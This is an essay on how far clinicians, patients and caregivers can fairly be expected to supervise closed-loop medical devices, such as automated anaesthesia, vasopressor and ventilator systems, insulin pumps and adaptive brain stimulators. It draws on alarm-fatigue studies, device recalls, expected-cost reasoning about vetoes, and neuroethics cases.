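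Lack of practice also makes a fault harder to diagnose. An inexperienced operator overcorrects, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own adjustment. For example, if an anaesthetist takes over from failed software and gives too much propofol, and the patient's blood pressure then falls, she can't tell whether the cause is the drug or bleeding.

An anaesthetist who suddenly gets back control of three drugs also has to catch up. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. The anaesthetist has no time to do this, so her first decisions rest on very little information.

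Bainbridge's best-known claim, based on laboratory studies of vigilance, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This would help to excuse the anaesthetist whose mind wanders in the third hour of an uneventful operation. But an anaesthetist has other tasks that break up the monotony, so the laboratory figure is a warning rather than a measured limit for her job. Making her write down the readings would not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

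The makers of closed-loop devices still ask for this kind of attention. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) reports the Japanese trial in which software kept anaesthesia at an appropriate level for more of the operation than anaesthetists did. The paper concludes that an anaesthetist should monitor the software continuously and respond quickly if a sensor or an infusion line fails.

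Bainbridge argued that if a computer is installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, so supervising it is "an impossible task". That seems too strong for most closed-loop medical devices. An anaesthetist doesn't have to repeat the software's calculations, because she can judge the result by looking at the patient. But she does need some way of seeing the result that doesn't depend on the device.

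Bainbridge recommended that operators stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least experience of taking over. Hospitals would probably have to rely on simulators. If the software controls anaesthesia better than a person does, patients would get worse care whenever an anaesthetist took control just to stay in practice.

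### How often do clinicians catch a bad decision?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which gives some grounds for optimism. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses presented as an AI system's recommendations. The researchers had invented these recommendations, and two of the six were dangerously high or low. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which is in effect a veto.

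The 38 doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. If we include cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, 92% would probably have been stopped. A nurse following a script then argued for the unsafe dose, and only two of the doctors gave way.

They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In total, they made about 63 justified vetoes and 44 needless ones. A real device would presumably make unsafe decisions far less often than the one in three in the experiment. If 10 in every 1,000 decisions were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would make about 8 justified vetoes and 287 needless ones. In practice they would probably learn to trust the device and veto less often, but then they might let more of the unsafe decisions through.

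The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

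Differences in task design probably explain part of the contrast. Festor and colleagues had doctors examine the patient and choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, so each doctor had her own answer to compare it with. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew the system had never been tested prospectively. Warnings alone don't seem to be enough, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing the system was unreliable.

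According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, people defer more to an automated system as its output becomes harder to verify. The review also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

A closed-loop device is hard to check because it adjusts treatment before a clinician has judged what the adjustment should be. If an anaesthetist had to work out her own propofol dose before each adjustment, the software would be of little use. She would do better to decide beforehand what would make her intervene, such as a dose twice what she expects for the patient.

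Even without automation, clinicians can be slow to recognise an emergency. In the simulated operations described in *Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment*, many anaesthetists declared a crisis only when mean blood pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg or the patient had already deteriorated significantly. Those in charge of the patient and those observing used similar thresholds. A device that keeps blood pressure up could delay that signal further.

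None of these experiments tested whether a clinician notices a fault that develops quietly in a closed-loop device during hours of normal work. The doctors and radiologists saw a recommendation and knew they had to judge it, and the volunteers with the robotic hand knew that a stop command was coming.

### When the device and the clinician rely on the same sensor

Suppose a pump adjusts a patient's noradrenaline to hold his mean blood pressure at 70 mmHg. It gets its readings from a fluid-filled line in his artery, connected to a pressure sensor fixed level with his heart. The sensor slips down 30 centimetres, and the extra column of fluid adds about 22 mmHg to every reading. The pump cuts the noradrenaline until the reading returns to 70, and the patient's true pressure settles at about 48, which is dangerously low.

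However often the nurse checks the monitor, she sees 70, because the pump adjusts the dose until the screen shows 70, whether or not the sensor is right. She is paying attention and her veto works, but it adds no independent check. An ordinary blood pressure cuff on the patient's arm would reveal the error in under a minute. A glance at the pump might too, if she wondered why a patient who needed a high dose an hour ago now needed almost none.

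The blood pressure on the screen can mislead her even when the sensor is accurate. If the patient is bleeding internally, the pump holds his pressure at 70 by giving more and more noradrenaline, until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and make their failures obvious. Under that recommendation, this pump would sound an alarm when the dose rises steeply, even if the blood pressure is on target.

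Many closed-loop devices work from an indirect measurement. A ventilator that adjusts oxygen may rely on a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, instead of a blood sample. The FDA points out that oximeters can be less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when accuracy matters most. In carbon monoxide poisoning, a standard oximeter can show a normal reading while the blood carries far too little oxygen. Nothing in that reading would make the ventilator give more oxygen, and the doctor sees the same reading.

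The largest trial of Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilation mode excluded patients whose oximeter readings were likely to be unreliable, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an online appraisal of the trial. That was sensible for the patients, but it means the trial can't show how well staff would have noticed unreliable readings.

Engineers can build some safeguards into a device. When the brain-activity signal is poor, the software that Nagata and colleagues tested raises its propofol target over time. It also never lets the target fall below a fixed minimum. Both measures would help the patient with the loose electrode, whose software cut his propofol because he seemed deeply unconscious. The first works only if the software detects that the signal is bad, while the minimum applies regardless. But the minimum can also keep the dose too high. One patient in the trial was repeatedly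 more deeply sedated than intended while the software was already at its minimum and could not reduce the dose further.

A test, like a supervisor, can miss an error if it relies on the same data as the device. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* reports that in computer simulations a fluid controller kept working even when its main measurement strayed widely from the true value. But the designers had built the controller and the simulator from the same patient data, and they acknowledged that the simulations might not have revealed an error in that data.

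### Alarms that are usually false

Nobody can watch a steady display for hours, so hospitals rely on many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Of more than 2.5 million alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about eight an hour. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

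Clinicians hear alarms from treatment equipment as well as from monitors. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours of observation in a coronary care unit, and 199 of them came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other such equipment.

Other estimates of the share of false alarms differ widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which about 71% of alarms were valid and only 15% false. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as false. An alarm for a dip in oxygen is valid if the dip happened, but the nurse has nothing to do if the level recovers in seconds. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for one fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, but 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care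 Units* reports that between 5% and 13% of alarms lead to any clinical response.

Clinicians who hear hundreds of such alarms stop reacting to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a death in an American hospital that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before his heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

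### One real alarm in 2,100

Even an alarm that catches most faults can be weak evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a closed-loop device develops one dangerous fault per 1,000 hours of use. Its alarm catches 95% of these faults but also goes off falsely twice an hour, a modest rate by the standards of the San Francisco units. Over 1,000 hours, the clinician can expect 0.95 real alarms and 2,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1 in 2,100.

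Should she stop the device? It depends on what each mistake would cost. Call the cost of a needless stop S and the cost of a missed fault H, and let p be the probability that there is a fault. If she stops the device, she pays S whenever there was no fault, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × S. If she leaves it running, she pays H whenever there was one, so her expected cost is p × H. Stopping is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

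p > S / (S + H)

If a missed fault is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping the device is justified only when the probability of a fault is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. After a single alarm, the probability is about half that. On these numbers, a clinician who knows only that the alarm has sounded should leave the device running, even though this will sometimes leave a dangerous fault in place.

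If a missed fault were 3,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping the device would fall to about 0.03%, and she should stop it at every alarm. Whether she should stop it therefore depends a good deal on how much harm a needless stop does.

### What a needless veto costs

Stopping a device needlessly may expose the patient to worse treatment, because a person then has to take over. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, combined randomised trials that compared automatic and manual control of drugs that raise blood pressure. With automatic control, the share of time patients spent in the target range was about 34 percentage points higher, and the share they spent with low blood pressure was about 18 points lower. If the second difference applied to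 a patient whose nurse had needlessly switched to manual control, the patient would spend about 11 more minutes of each hour with low blood pressure.

The trials were small, and most observation periods lasted a few hours. They didn't show that automatic control reduced complications, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference either way. But an older trial of 39 patients with septic shock, summarised in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, found that patients came off noradrenaline sooner when software reduced the dose than when clinicians did (a median of 28.5 hours compared with 57.5).

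For ventilators, a needless return to conventional control looks less harmful. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the INTELLiVENT-ASV trial of 1,201 patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. In the first 28 days, the median time alive and off the ventilator was 16.7 days with the automated mode and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Death rates were similar. The automated mode kept patients within better ventilation limits, but The Bottom Line notes that this result comes from the 13% of patients with enough data. It adds that the comparison group received expert care under a strict protocol, so a hospital with fewer specialists might lose more by switching the automation off.

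Automated systems don't always do better than standard care, even on the measures that usually favour them. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial of automatic painkiller dosing during burn surgery, patients' depth of anaesthesia was on target 37% of the time with the automatic system and 43% with standard care. That difference, too, could have been due to chance.

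The consequences of a needless stop therefore depend on staffing as well as the device. They are minor when a skilled nurse is at the bedside with nothing else to do. On a short-staffed night, when she would have to leave another patient to adjust the drug by hand, they are much more serious, so she has less reason to stop the device in response to the same alarm.

### What a cheap check changes

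The clinician can check other evidence about the patient before deciding whether to stop the device or ignore the alarm. The nurse scientists in San Francisco did this kind of check when they reviewed the alarms. They marked an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the pressure in the patient's artery had not fallen.

Suppose the clinician has a check of this kind that takes 15 seconds and shows something abnormal in 90% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. In 1,000 hours, she will see an abnormal result for about 0.86 real alarms and 100 false ones. The chance of a fault after an abnormal result is therefore about 1 in 118, or 0.85%, which is more than eight times the threshold for stopping. After a normal result, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, so she can leave the device alone.

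The table compares three ways of responding over 1,000 hours. It assumes that a missed fault is as bad as 1,000 needless stops and that stopping after a real alarm prevents the harm.

| Response to alarms | Needless stops | Faults missed, on average | Total cost, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stop the device every time | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 |
| Check, and stop if the result is abnormal | 100 | 0.145 | 245, plus the cost of about 2,000 checks |

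Checking is the best of the three options as long as each check is less than about 0.38 times as bad as a needless stop. At 15 seconds each, the checks would take a little over eight hours in total.

The check has to be independent of whatever caused the alarm. A second look at a misleading reading is no more likely to show something abnormal during a real fault than during a false alarm, so the probability of a real fault would stay at 1 in 2,100. Doctors don't necessarily look for independent evidence. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their doctors and found that an unsafe recommendation made them look more at the AI's screen but not more at the patient's chart or monitor, possibly because they had already examined both.

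Hospitals don't always make the independent evidence easy to see. In San Francisco, the monitoring system recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity. The reviewers could consult all of them, but a nurse looking at the bedside screen could see only two. Drew and colleagues found that weak signals in some views caused false alarms even though the heartbeat was clear in others.

### The nurse who ignored the real alarm

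Suppose a nurse hears an alarm from this device, leaves the device running, and the patient is injured. An investigator knows afterwards that the alarm was real. But when it sounded, nothing distinguished it from the 2,000 or so false ones, and the alarm alone did not justify a veto. It would therefore be unfair to blame the nurse for not stopping the device.

It might be fair to blame her for not checking. If the arterial pressure was on the screen in front of her and she was free to look, she neglected an easy check that would probably have shown her the fault. But a conscientious nurse with 2,000 alarms to check will miss some, because she may be with another patient when one sounds. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that nurses often have to choose between alarms from different patients. If she checks nearly every alarm and misses the real one, she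 has been unlucky rather than careless. But a nurse who never checks deserves the same criticism as a colleague who ignored just as many alarms on a ward where nobody was hurt, as with Fischer's two drunk drivers.

The clinician may not have decided to ignore the alarm. The staff in the 2010 case did not remember hearing the alarms, and a person can't weigh the probabilities and consequences of ignoring a sound she no longer notices. If hundreds of false alarms would make anyone less responsive, her lapse is weak evidence of how much she cares about the patient.

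People other than the supervising nurse are largely responsible for the number of false alarms. Drew and colleagues traced the excess to patients' conditions, the monitors' algorithms and unsuitable settings. Their hospital had chosen to make the atrial fibrillation alarm audible, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message, and a patient who is always in that rhythm can set it off repeatedly. If the manufacturer and the hospital could cut the false alarms in the example from two an hour to one every ten hours, without missing more faults, about 1 alarm in 106 would be real. A single alarm would then be reason enough to stop the device, and a nurse who heard it and left the device running would have much less of an excuse.

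## What can be expected of patients who supervise their own device?

A woman who wears an insulin pump usually has much less training than a nurse who supervises a ventilator and, unlike the nurse, has nobody to take over at the end of a shift. Low blood glucose, which she is supposed to prevent, can also impair the thinking she needs to prevent it. People with brain stimulators face a related difficulty, because the stimulation may change the mood or judgment they would rely on when deciding whether to stop it.

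### What the wearer of an insulin pump can see and change

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing who oversees an automated system, what they can see and what they can do about it. In its worked example of automated insulin delivery, the overseer is mainly the patient. Her pump or phone shows her current and predicted glucose, an arrow for the direction of change, and how much of the insulin already delivered is still active. She compares these with how she feels and what she has recently eaten or done. If something looks wrong, she can give a dose by hand, set a temporary target, check her blood with a finger-prick test or switch off the automation.

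The patient does not have access to other controls. In the template, clinicians adjust the basic therapy settings, with routine reviews every three months, and the manufacturer updates the software. Clinicians and engineers may also be able to look up why the algorithm made a particular adjustment, for example because it had reached a safety limit, while the patient may see only that the pump gave less insulin than she expected.

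Overruling the pump can also harm the patient. James, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*, cite research warning that users who enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten, or override the algorithm's recommendations, can destabilise their glucose and make a dangerous low more likely. A user who intervenes at every odd reading is therefore not necessarily a better supervisor than one who mostly leaves the pump alone.

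Gaube and colleagues describe the user's monitoring as continuous, with checks several times an hour. Three checks an hour over a 16-hour day come to 48 a day, or about 17,500 a year. This is hard to reconcile with another goal in the template, keeping the patient's mental workload sustainable. A careful user might plausibly check this often on a difficult day, but if it were a duty, most users would breach it within the first few hours of the day.

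### When the sensor is wrong

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could give readings below the true level. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* puts the number of affected sensors at about 3 million and gives an earlier count of more than 700 injuries, about 60 of them in the United States, where nobody had died. The FDA's figures don't separate people who injected insulin by hand from people whose pumps were acting on the readings.

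Suppose a woman's true glucose is 250 mg/dL, which is too high, but her sensor reads 90. Her pump cuts the flow of insulin, and her true glucose keeps rising. If the reading drifts lower, the pump may sound a low-glucose alarm, and she may drink some juice, which raises her glucose further. The screen shows the same wrong number, so to catch the error she has to notice signs of high glucose, such as thirst and frequent urination, and then test a drop of blood from her finger.

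Abbott told users to rely on a blood test whenever the readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. The test takes about a minute, and a person whose glucose is rising can usually still think clearly for hours. If she vomits all evening while the screen shows 90, and she has learned what that can mean, it may be fair to criticise her for not testing. But thirst on a hot afternoon is only weak evidence that the sensor is wrong. The FDA also notes that these sensors are intended to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions, so she had good reason to stop routine testing.

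A sensor that reads too high gives her less time. Suppose her true glucose is 110 mg/dL, the sensor reads 210, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. The pump gives 1.2 units to bring the reading down to 150. The screen then shows 150, as intended, but her true glucose has fallen to 50. The blood-pressure sensor that slipped down the bed also made a failure look like a success on the screen.

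At a blood glucose of 50 mg/dL, many people have trouble thinking. The brain needs a steady supply of glucose, and when glucose runs short a person may become slow, irritable or confused, and may insist that she is fine. A severe low can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

A finger-prick test in the first half-hour would expose the error, but she has no reason to do one. She feels well, and a reading of 210 after lunch isn't unusual. Her first reason to test comes when she starts to shake or sweat. This usually happens before she becomes confused, so she briefly has both a warning and the judgment to act on it. People who have had many lows can lose these early symptoms, and for them confusion may come first.

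Under the template, the user should consider her own mental capacity when she assesses a risk. A tired person can follow that advice, but a confused person may not realise that she is confused. She then lacks self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, so it isn't fair to blame her for what she fails to do. She may still be answerable for something she did while thinking clearly, such as wearing a sensor for weeks after reading a letter with instructions to throw it away.

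Pump software can cause low blood sugar even when the sensor is accurate. PlainRecalls lists an October 2025 recall of 122,958 Tandem pumps that could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. The FDA recorded another defect that could make Tandem's software estimate the glucose trend incorrectly after a gap in the sensor data and deliver too much or too little insulin. Once extra insulin is in the user's body, she needs sugar, so glucose tablets in her pocket may give her more causal power than the stop button.

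### Alarms and the sleeping user

One of the main attractions of automated pumps is that they adjust insulin through the night. A user who is asleep cannot supervise the pump unless an alarm wakes her. Gaube and colleagues describe alarms that grow louder and devices that vibrate, but they also list alarm fatigue among the risks. One cause of needless alarms at night is the "compression low", a falsely low reading that can occur when a person lies on her sensor.

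Suppose a patient gets two alarms a week while asleep and wakes for 95% of them. She will sleep through about five a year, or about one if she wakes for 99%. A few of the missed alarms may be real, and it would be odd to call her careless for being asleep at night.

A fault in Tandem's Mobi pump can make a patient's insulin supply depend on how she responds to an alarm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some of these pumps wrongly detect a blockage in the flow of insulin, stop delivery and sound an alarm. Insulin stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The user's task is the reverse of a veto, since she has to restart a pump that has stopped itself. If she silences the alarm half-awake and falls asleep again before resuming delivery, she gets no insulin.

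Sometimes the part that is supposed to alert the user causes the failure. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Tandem t:slim X2 describes faulty speaker wiring that can make the pump malfunction and stop delivering insulin. HCAM's *FDA Alert* reports 59 injuries and no deaths associated with this fault, and warns that the user may also lose her live glucose readings. On the Mobi, software could wrongly detect a failure in the motor that makes the pump vibrate to alert the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for that pump tells users to silence the alarm, switch to their backup method of delivering insulin and check their blood sugar regularly.

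Other faults may not trigger an alarm. Insulet announced in 2026 that some of its disposable insulin pods had a small tear in the tube just above the skin, so insulin could leak out instead of entering the body. Users might feel wetness or smell insulin, but the company acknowledged that they might notice nothing. The problem affected about 7 million pods, most of them already used or expired.

| Fault | What the user might notice | Reported harm |
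|---|---|---|
| Abbott sensors that read too low | Symptoms or a blood test that contradict the reading | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
| Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detect a blockage | An alarm | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths |
| Tandem t:slim X2 pumps with faulty speaker wiring | A pump that has stopped working, possibly with no glucose readings | 59 injuries, no deaths |
| Insulet pods with a torn tube | Wet skin, the smell of insulin, or nothing | 24 serious events, no deaths |

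The largest number of injuries comes from a fault that sets off an alarm every time, so it is hard to argue that users are safe because they can hear an alarm. This doesn't prove that alarms work badly, because the four products have different numbers of users and companies may count injuries differently. The figures also don't show whether an injured user ignored her pump or restarted it eight times in a night and still missed hours of insulin.

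### Children and the people who watch over them

Abbott's sensors are for people aged four and over. A four-year-old can't interpret a trend arrow or tell her teacher that her blood sugar feels low, so an adult has to supervise. Gaube and colleagues note that caregivers without formal medical education may be the main operators of a child's device, and that a school nurse may do part of the job.

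A caregiver has a great advantage over a patient who supervises her own device, because the caregiver can still think clearly when the patient's glucose drops. A father can see that his daughter is pale and talking nonsense, test her blood and give her juice. An adult who lives alone has nobody to do this for her, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for living alone.

The father is at a disadvantage because he doesn't feel his daughter's symptoms and isn't always with her. He may be at work, and at night he is asleep in another room. If he follows her readings on his phone, he depends on the connection as well as the sensor. He also has to hand supervision over to the school in the morning and perhaps to a grandmother at the weekend, and each of them needs to know what the others have done. If the school nurse gives the girl insulin by injection and doesn't tell him, he may see a high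 reading at home and give her more.

Two supervisors can also be worse than one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring software, they found a risk that two overseers would share responsibility and neither would act. Parents who both receive the night alarm could each assume that the other has got up. If they have agreed which parent is on duty that night, it is fair to expect that parent to respond. If they haven't, both have failed to plan, which is much less serious than ignoring an alarm.

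Some parents set an alarm for three in the morning to check their child's blood sugar in case the sensor is wrong. This is admirable, and it may be sensible after a frightening episode or a recall letter. But making it a standing duty would be harsh, because parents who wake every night for years will be worse at every other part of caring for the child, including noticing when she is ill.

### Systems that patients build themselves

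Some people with diabetes build their own automated systems by connecting a commercial glucose sensor and pump with software that volunteers write and share online. James and colleagues say that these users often want more control over how the system behaves, or have needs that commercial products don't meet. In observational studies, their glucose results are often comparable with those of people using regulated systems. But people who build such systems are unusually motivated, so these results may not apply to others.

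A self-builder can see and change far more than other patients. She can read the code, adjust the algorithm and decide when to install an update. James and colleagues point out that she also takes over jobs a manufacturer would otherwise do, such as checking updates, controlling versions and keeping the system secure. No manufacturer is responsible for the whole system, and nobody has to collect reports of injuries or send a recall letter. A well-meant change to the settings or a late update can then cause harm.

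The Tandem recalls show that commercial software has dangerous defects too. But Tandem had to trace the defects and warn its customers, while a self-builder depends on volunteers to find defects and on herself to read their announcements regularly.

It seems fair to expect more of a patient who built her own system than of one who wears the pump her clinic prescribed. She chose the system, and it is reasonable to ask her to follow the project's warnings and to test a change cautiously before trusting it overnight. But even though she can read the code, she is no better placed than the wearer of a commercial pump to discover a mistake in an update that experienced programmers missed. Her decision to build the system may also have been a sensible response to years of poor glucose control.

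Her doctors can't do much of this supervision for her. James and colleagues describe British guidance for clinicians to support these patients without taking responsibility for the technology. The Australian Diabetes Society separates clinical care from technical support, while Diabetes Canada steers patients towards approved products. All three positions are understandable, since doctors shouldn't have to vouch for software they can't inspect. They also leave the patient as the only person at the appointment who knows which version she is running.

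James and colleagues don't think that openly published code is itself the problem. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on an algorithm that users originally developed. An organisation had taken responsibility for testing, documenting and updating the app, and its users can supervise it much as they would any other commercial system.

### What a brain stimulator lets its user change

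Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. In the adaptive version, the device also records brain activity and adjusts the pulses when it detects a pattern linked to the patient's symptoms.

Patients usually have some control. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) explains that clinicians set the overall limits and that patients can change settings within them, using a simpler programming device. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, nearly all of them from adaptive trials. One said that trial participants had a controller and could switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at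 any time. Switching to conventional stimulation is a fairly safe veto, like switching an insulin pump to its manual setting.

Clinicians sometimes withhold finer control. In patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the electrodes may stimulate part of the brain's reward system, and some of the researchers worried that patients would misuse the stimulation. One of these researchers approved of letting patients turn the device on or off but not adjust it. The researchers were more willing to give control to people with tremor, whose electrodes are in another part of the brain.

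An insulin pump keeps a record that its user can read, but a patient may not know that a stimulator has just changed its output. One researcher suggested that the stimulator could announce a planned change so the patient could refuse it. This would suit patients who can see their own tremor and judge whether they need less stimulation.

Adaptive stimulation for depression is still experimental. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial in which researchers first use temporary electrodes to find a place to stimulate and a brain signal that tracks the patient's symptoms. They then implant the NeuroPace device, which doctors already use for epilepsy, and compare stimulation that responds to the signal with stimulation on a fixed schedule. The comparison is blinded, so a participant would not normally know which kind she is getting. During that stage she can report how she feels,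 but she is poorly placed to supervise the automation.

### The funeral

*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) gives an example that extends a real case. A woman with depression who has an adaptive stimulator goes to the funeral of a dear friend. Her grief produces brain activity that the device classifies as worsening depression and counteracts. She realises that she isn't really sad and that she has said and done things that were out of place, and the other mourners think she is cold.

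Suppose the woman at the funeral had a controller in her bag. She could have switched off the adaptive mode before the service, but she would have had to foresee that the device would treat grief as a symptom. During the service, the stimulation suppressed the feeling that might have alerted her to a problem. An insulin overdose impairs judgment by depriving the brain of glucose, but a person who recovers from it can usually see that she was ill, whereas the woman at the funeral may feel perfectly well.

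She still has some judgment, though. In Lavazza's version she notices that she isn't sad, because she can compare what she feels with what she would expect to feel. It isn't clear that she should then turn the device off. Her mood may not change before the service ends, and stopping an effective treatment for severe depression carries its own risk. If she leaves the device on and apologises to the family afterwards, she has probably done as much as anyone could ask.

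The device can also err in the other direction. A researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed imagined a patient enjoying a weekend at a relative's wedding. The device mistakes his happiness for hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and changes the stimulation so that his symptoms return. This patient would feel worse and so have a reason to complain. A patient whom stimulation has made overconfident lacks that prompt, and may be less likely than anyone around him to think that anything needs correcting.

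In the study by Muñoz and colleagues, 13 of the 23 researchers (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and their control over stimulation. The worry was common among people who worked with the technology, but this figure does not measure how often stimulation impairs a patient's control. One researcher thought that patients understood how the device was set and trusted the team. The study included no interviews with patients.

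Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, argue that closed-loop stimulation may limit a person's ability to change her mind. Someone who goes for a drive can turn back if the trip was a bad idea. A closed-loop stimulator keeps restoring a brain state chosen during calibration, and that state may influence whether she wants to change it. A controller like the one in the trials partly addresses this objection because it lets her stop the automation, but it doesn't help if the stimulation has removed her wish to use the controller.

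### Untreated illness impairs judgment too

A patient's judgment was often impaired before the device interfered with it, which this argument can obscure. Severe depression can make a person believe that nothing will help, and a compulsion can drive her to do things she wishes she could stop doing. Pugh and colleagues argue that stimulation may increase her control over such impulses, weaken the impulses or relieve pain that prevents her from thinking. It may then make her a better supervisor than she would be without it.

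An imaginary patient from the literature, Betty, illustrates the difficulty. She agrees to stimulation for severe anorexia and her eating improves, but she becomes reluctant to continue because she regards anorexia as part of who she is. If that view is a product of the illness, her wish to stop is a poor guide to what she would want after careful thought. If the stimulation has shaped her judgment, her willingness to continue is also suspect. Betty cannot settle the matter herself, because she is never free of both influences.

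Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 77 works and found that writers increasingly see these technologies as enabling autonomy. They also warn that stimulation can change a patient's mood, desires and decisions in ways she neither expected nor endorsed. The evidence on either side is thin, since 65 of the works were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, and only two contained original quantitative data.

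A patient can sometimes decide, while competent, how he should be treated if he loses that competence. Pugh and colleagues discuss a real patient whose stimulator relieved a severe movement disorder but made him manic. While he was competent, his doctors asked him to choose between remaining bedridden without stimulation and living in a psychiatric ward with it. He chose stimulation. Pugh and colleagues compare him to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

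The man made that choice on medical advice, between two bad options, and accepted the ward as part of the arrangement. This weakens the case for tracing responsibility for whatever he did while manic back to that choice. The ward staff had taken over the supervision he could no longer provide. It would make little sense to blame him for not switching off the stimulator during a manic episode, when everyone had agreed beforehand that he couldn't be relied on to judge his own condition.

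Tracing works better for another of their imaginary patients, Carl. Stimulation controls his Parkinson's disease but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. If Carl turned it on before going into town, knowing what it does to him, he would be answerable for that decision even if he had little control over himself an hour later. He can take this precaution because he knows about the side effect and can choose when to start stimulation, but a patient whose stimulator adjusts itself may lack both that knowledge and that choice.

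### How much watching is fair to ask?

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, returns to the funeral example and recommends asking the user before the device stimulates her brain. Richter acknowledges that asking her several times a day would be impractical. It would also make the user responsible for understanding how the device affects her in different situations. And a person with depression may not be willing to activate the treatment when she most needs it.

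Many patients don't want that much control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most people with conventional stimulators preferred clinicians to have the main control over the settings. After years of managing an illness, a person may want to think about something else without being lazy or too trusting. A device that prompts her for approval all day leaves her with some of the work it was supposed to take away.

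It would be reasonable to expect the wearer of an insulin pump to respond to alarms when she is awake, test her blood when her symptoms contradict the screen, keep backup insulin and sugar within reach, and act on a recall letter. None of this requires her to look at the pump 48 times a day. She will still miss some faults, including a sensor that reads slightly wrong for a week and a leak that she can't feel or smell.

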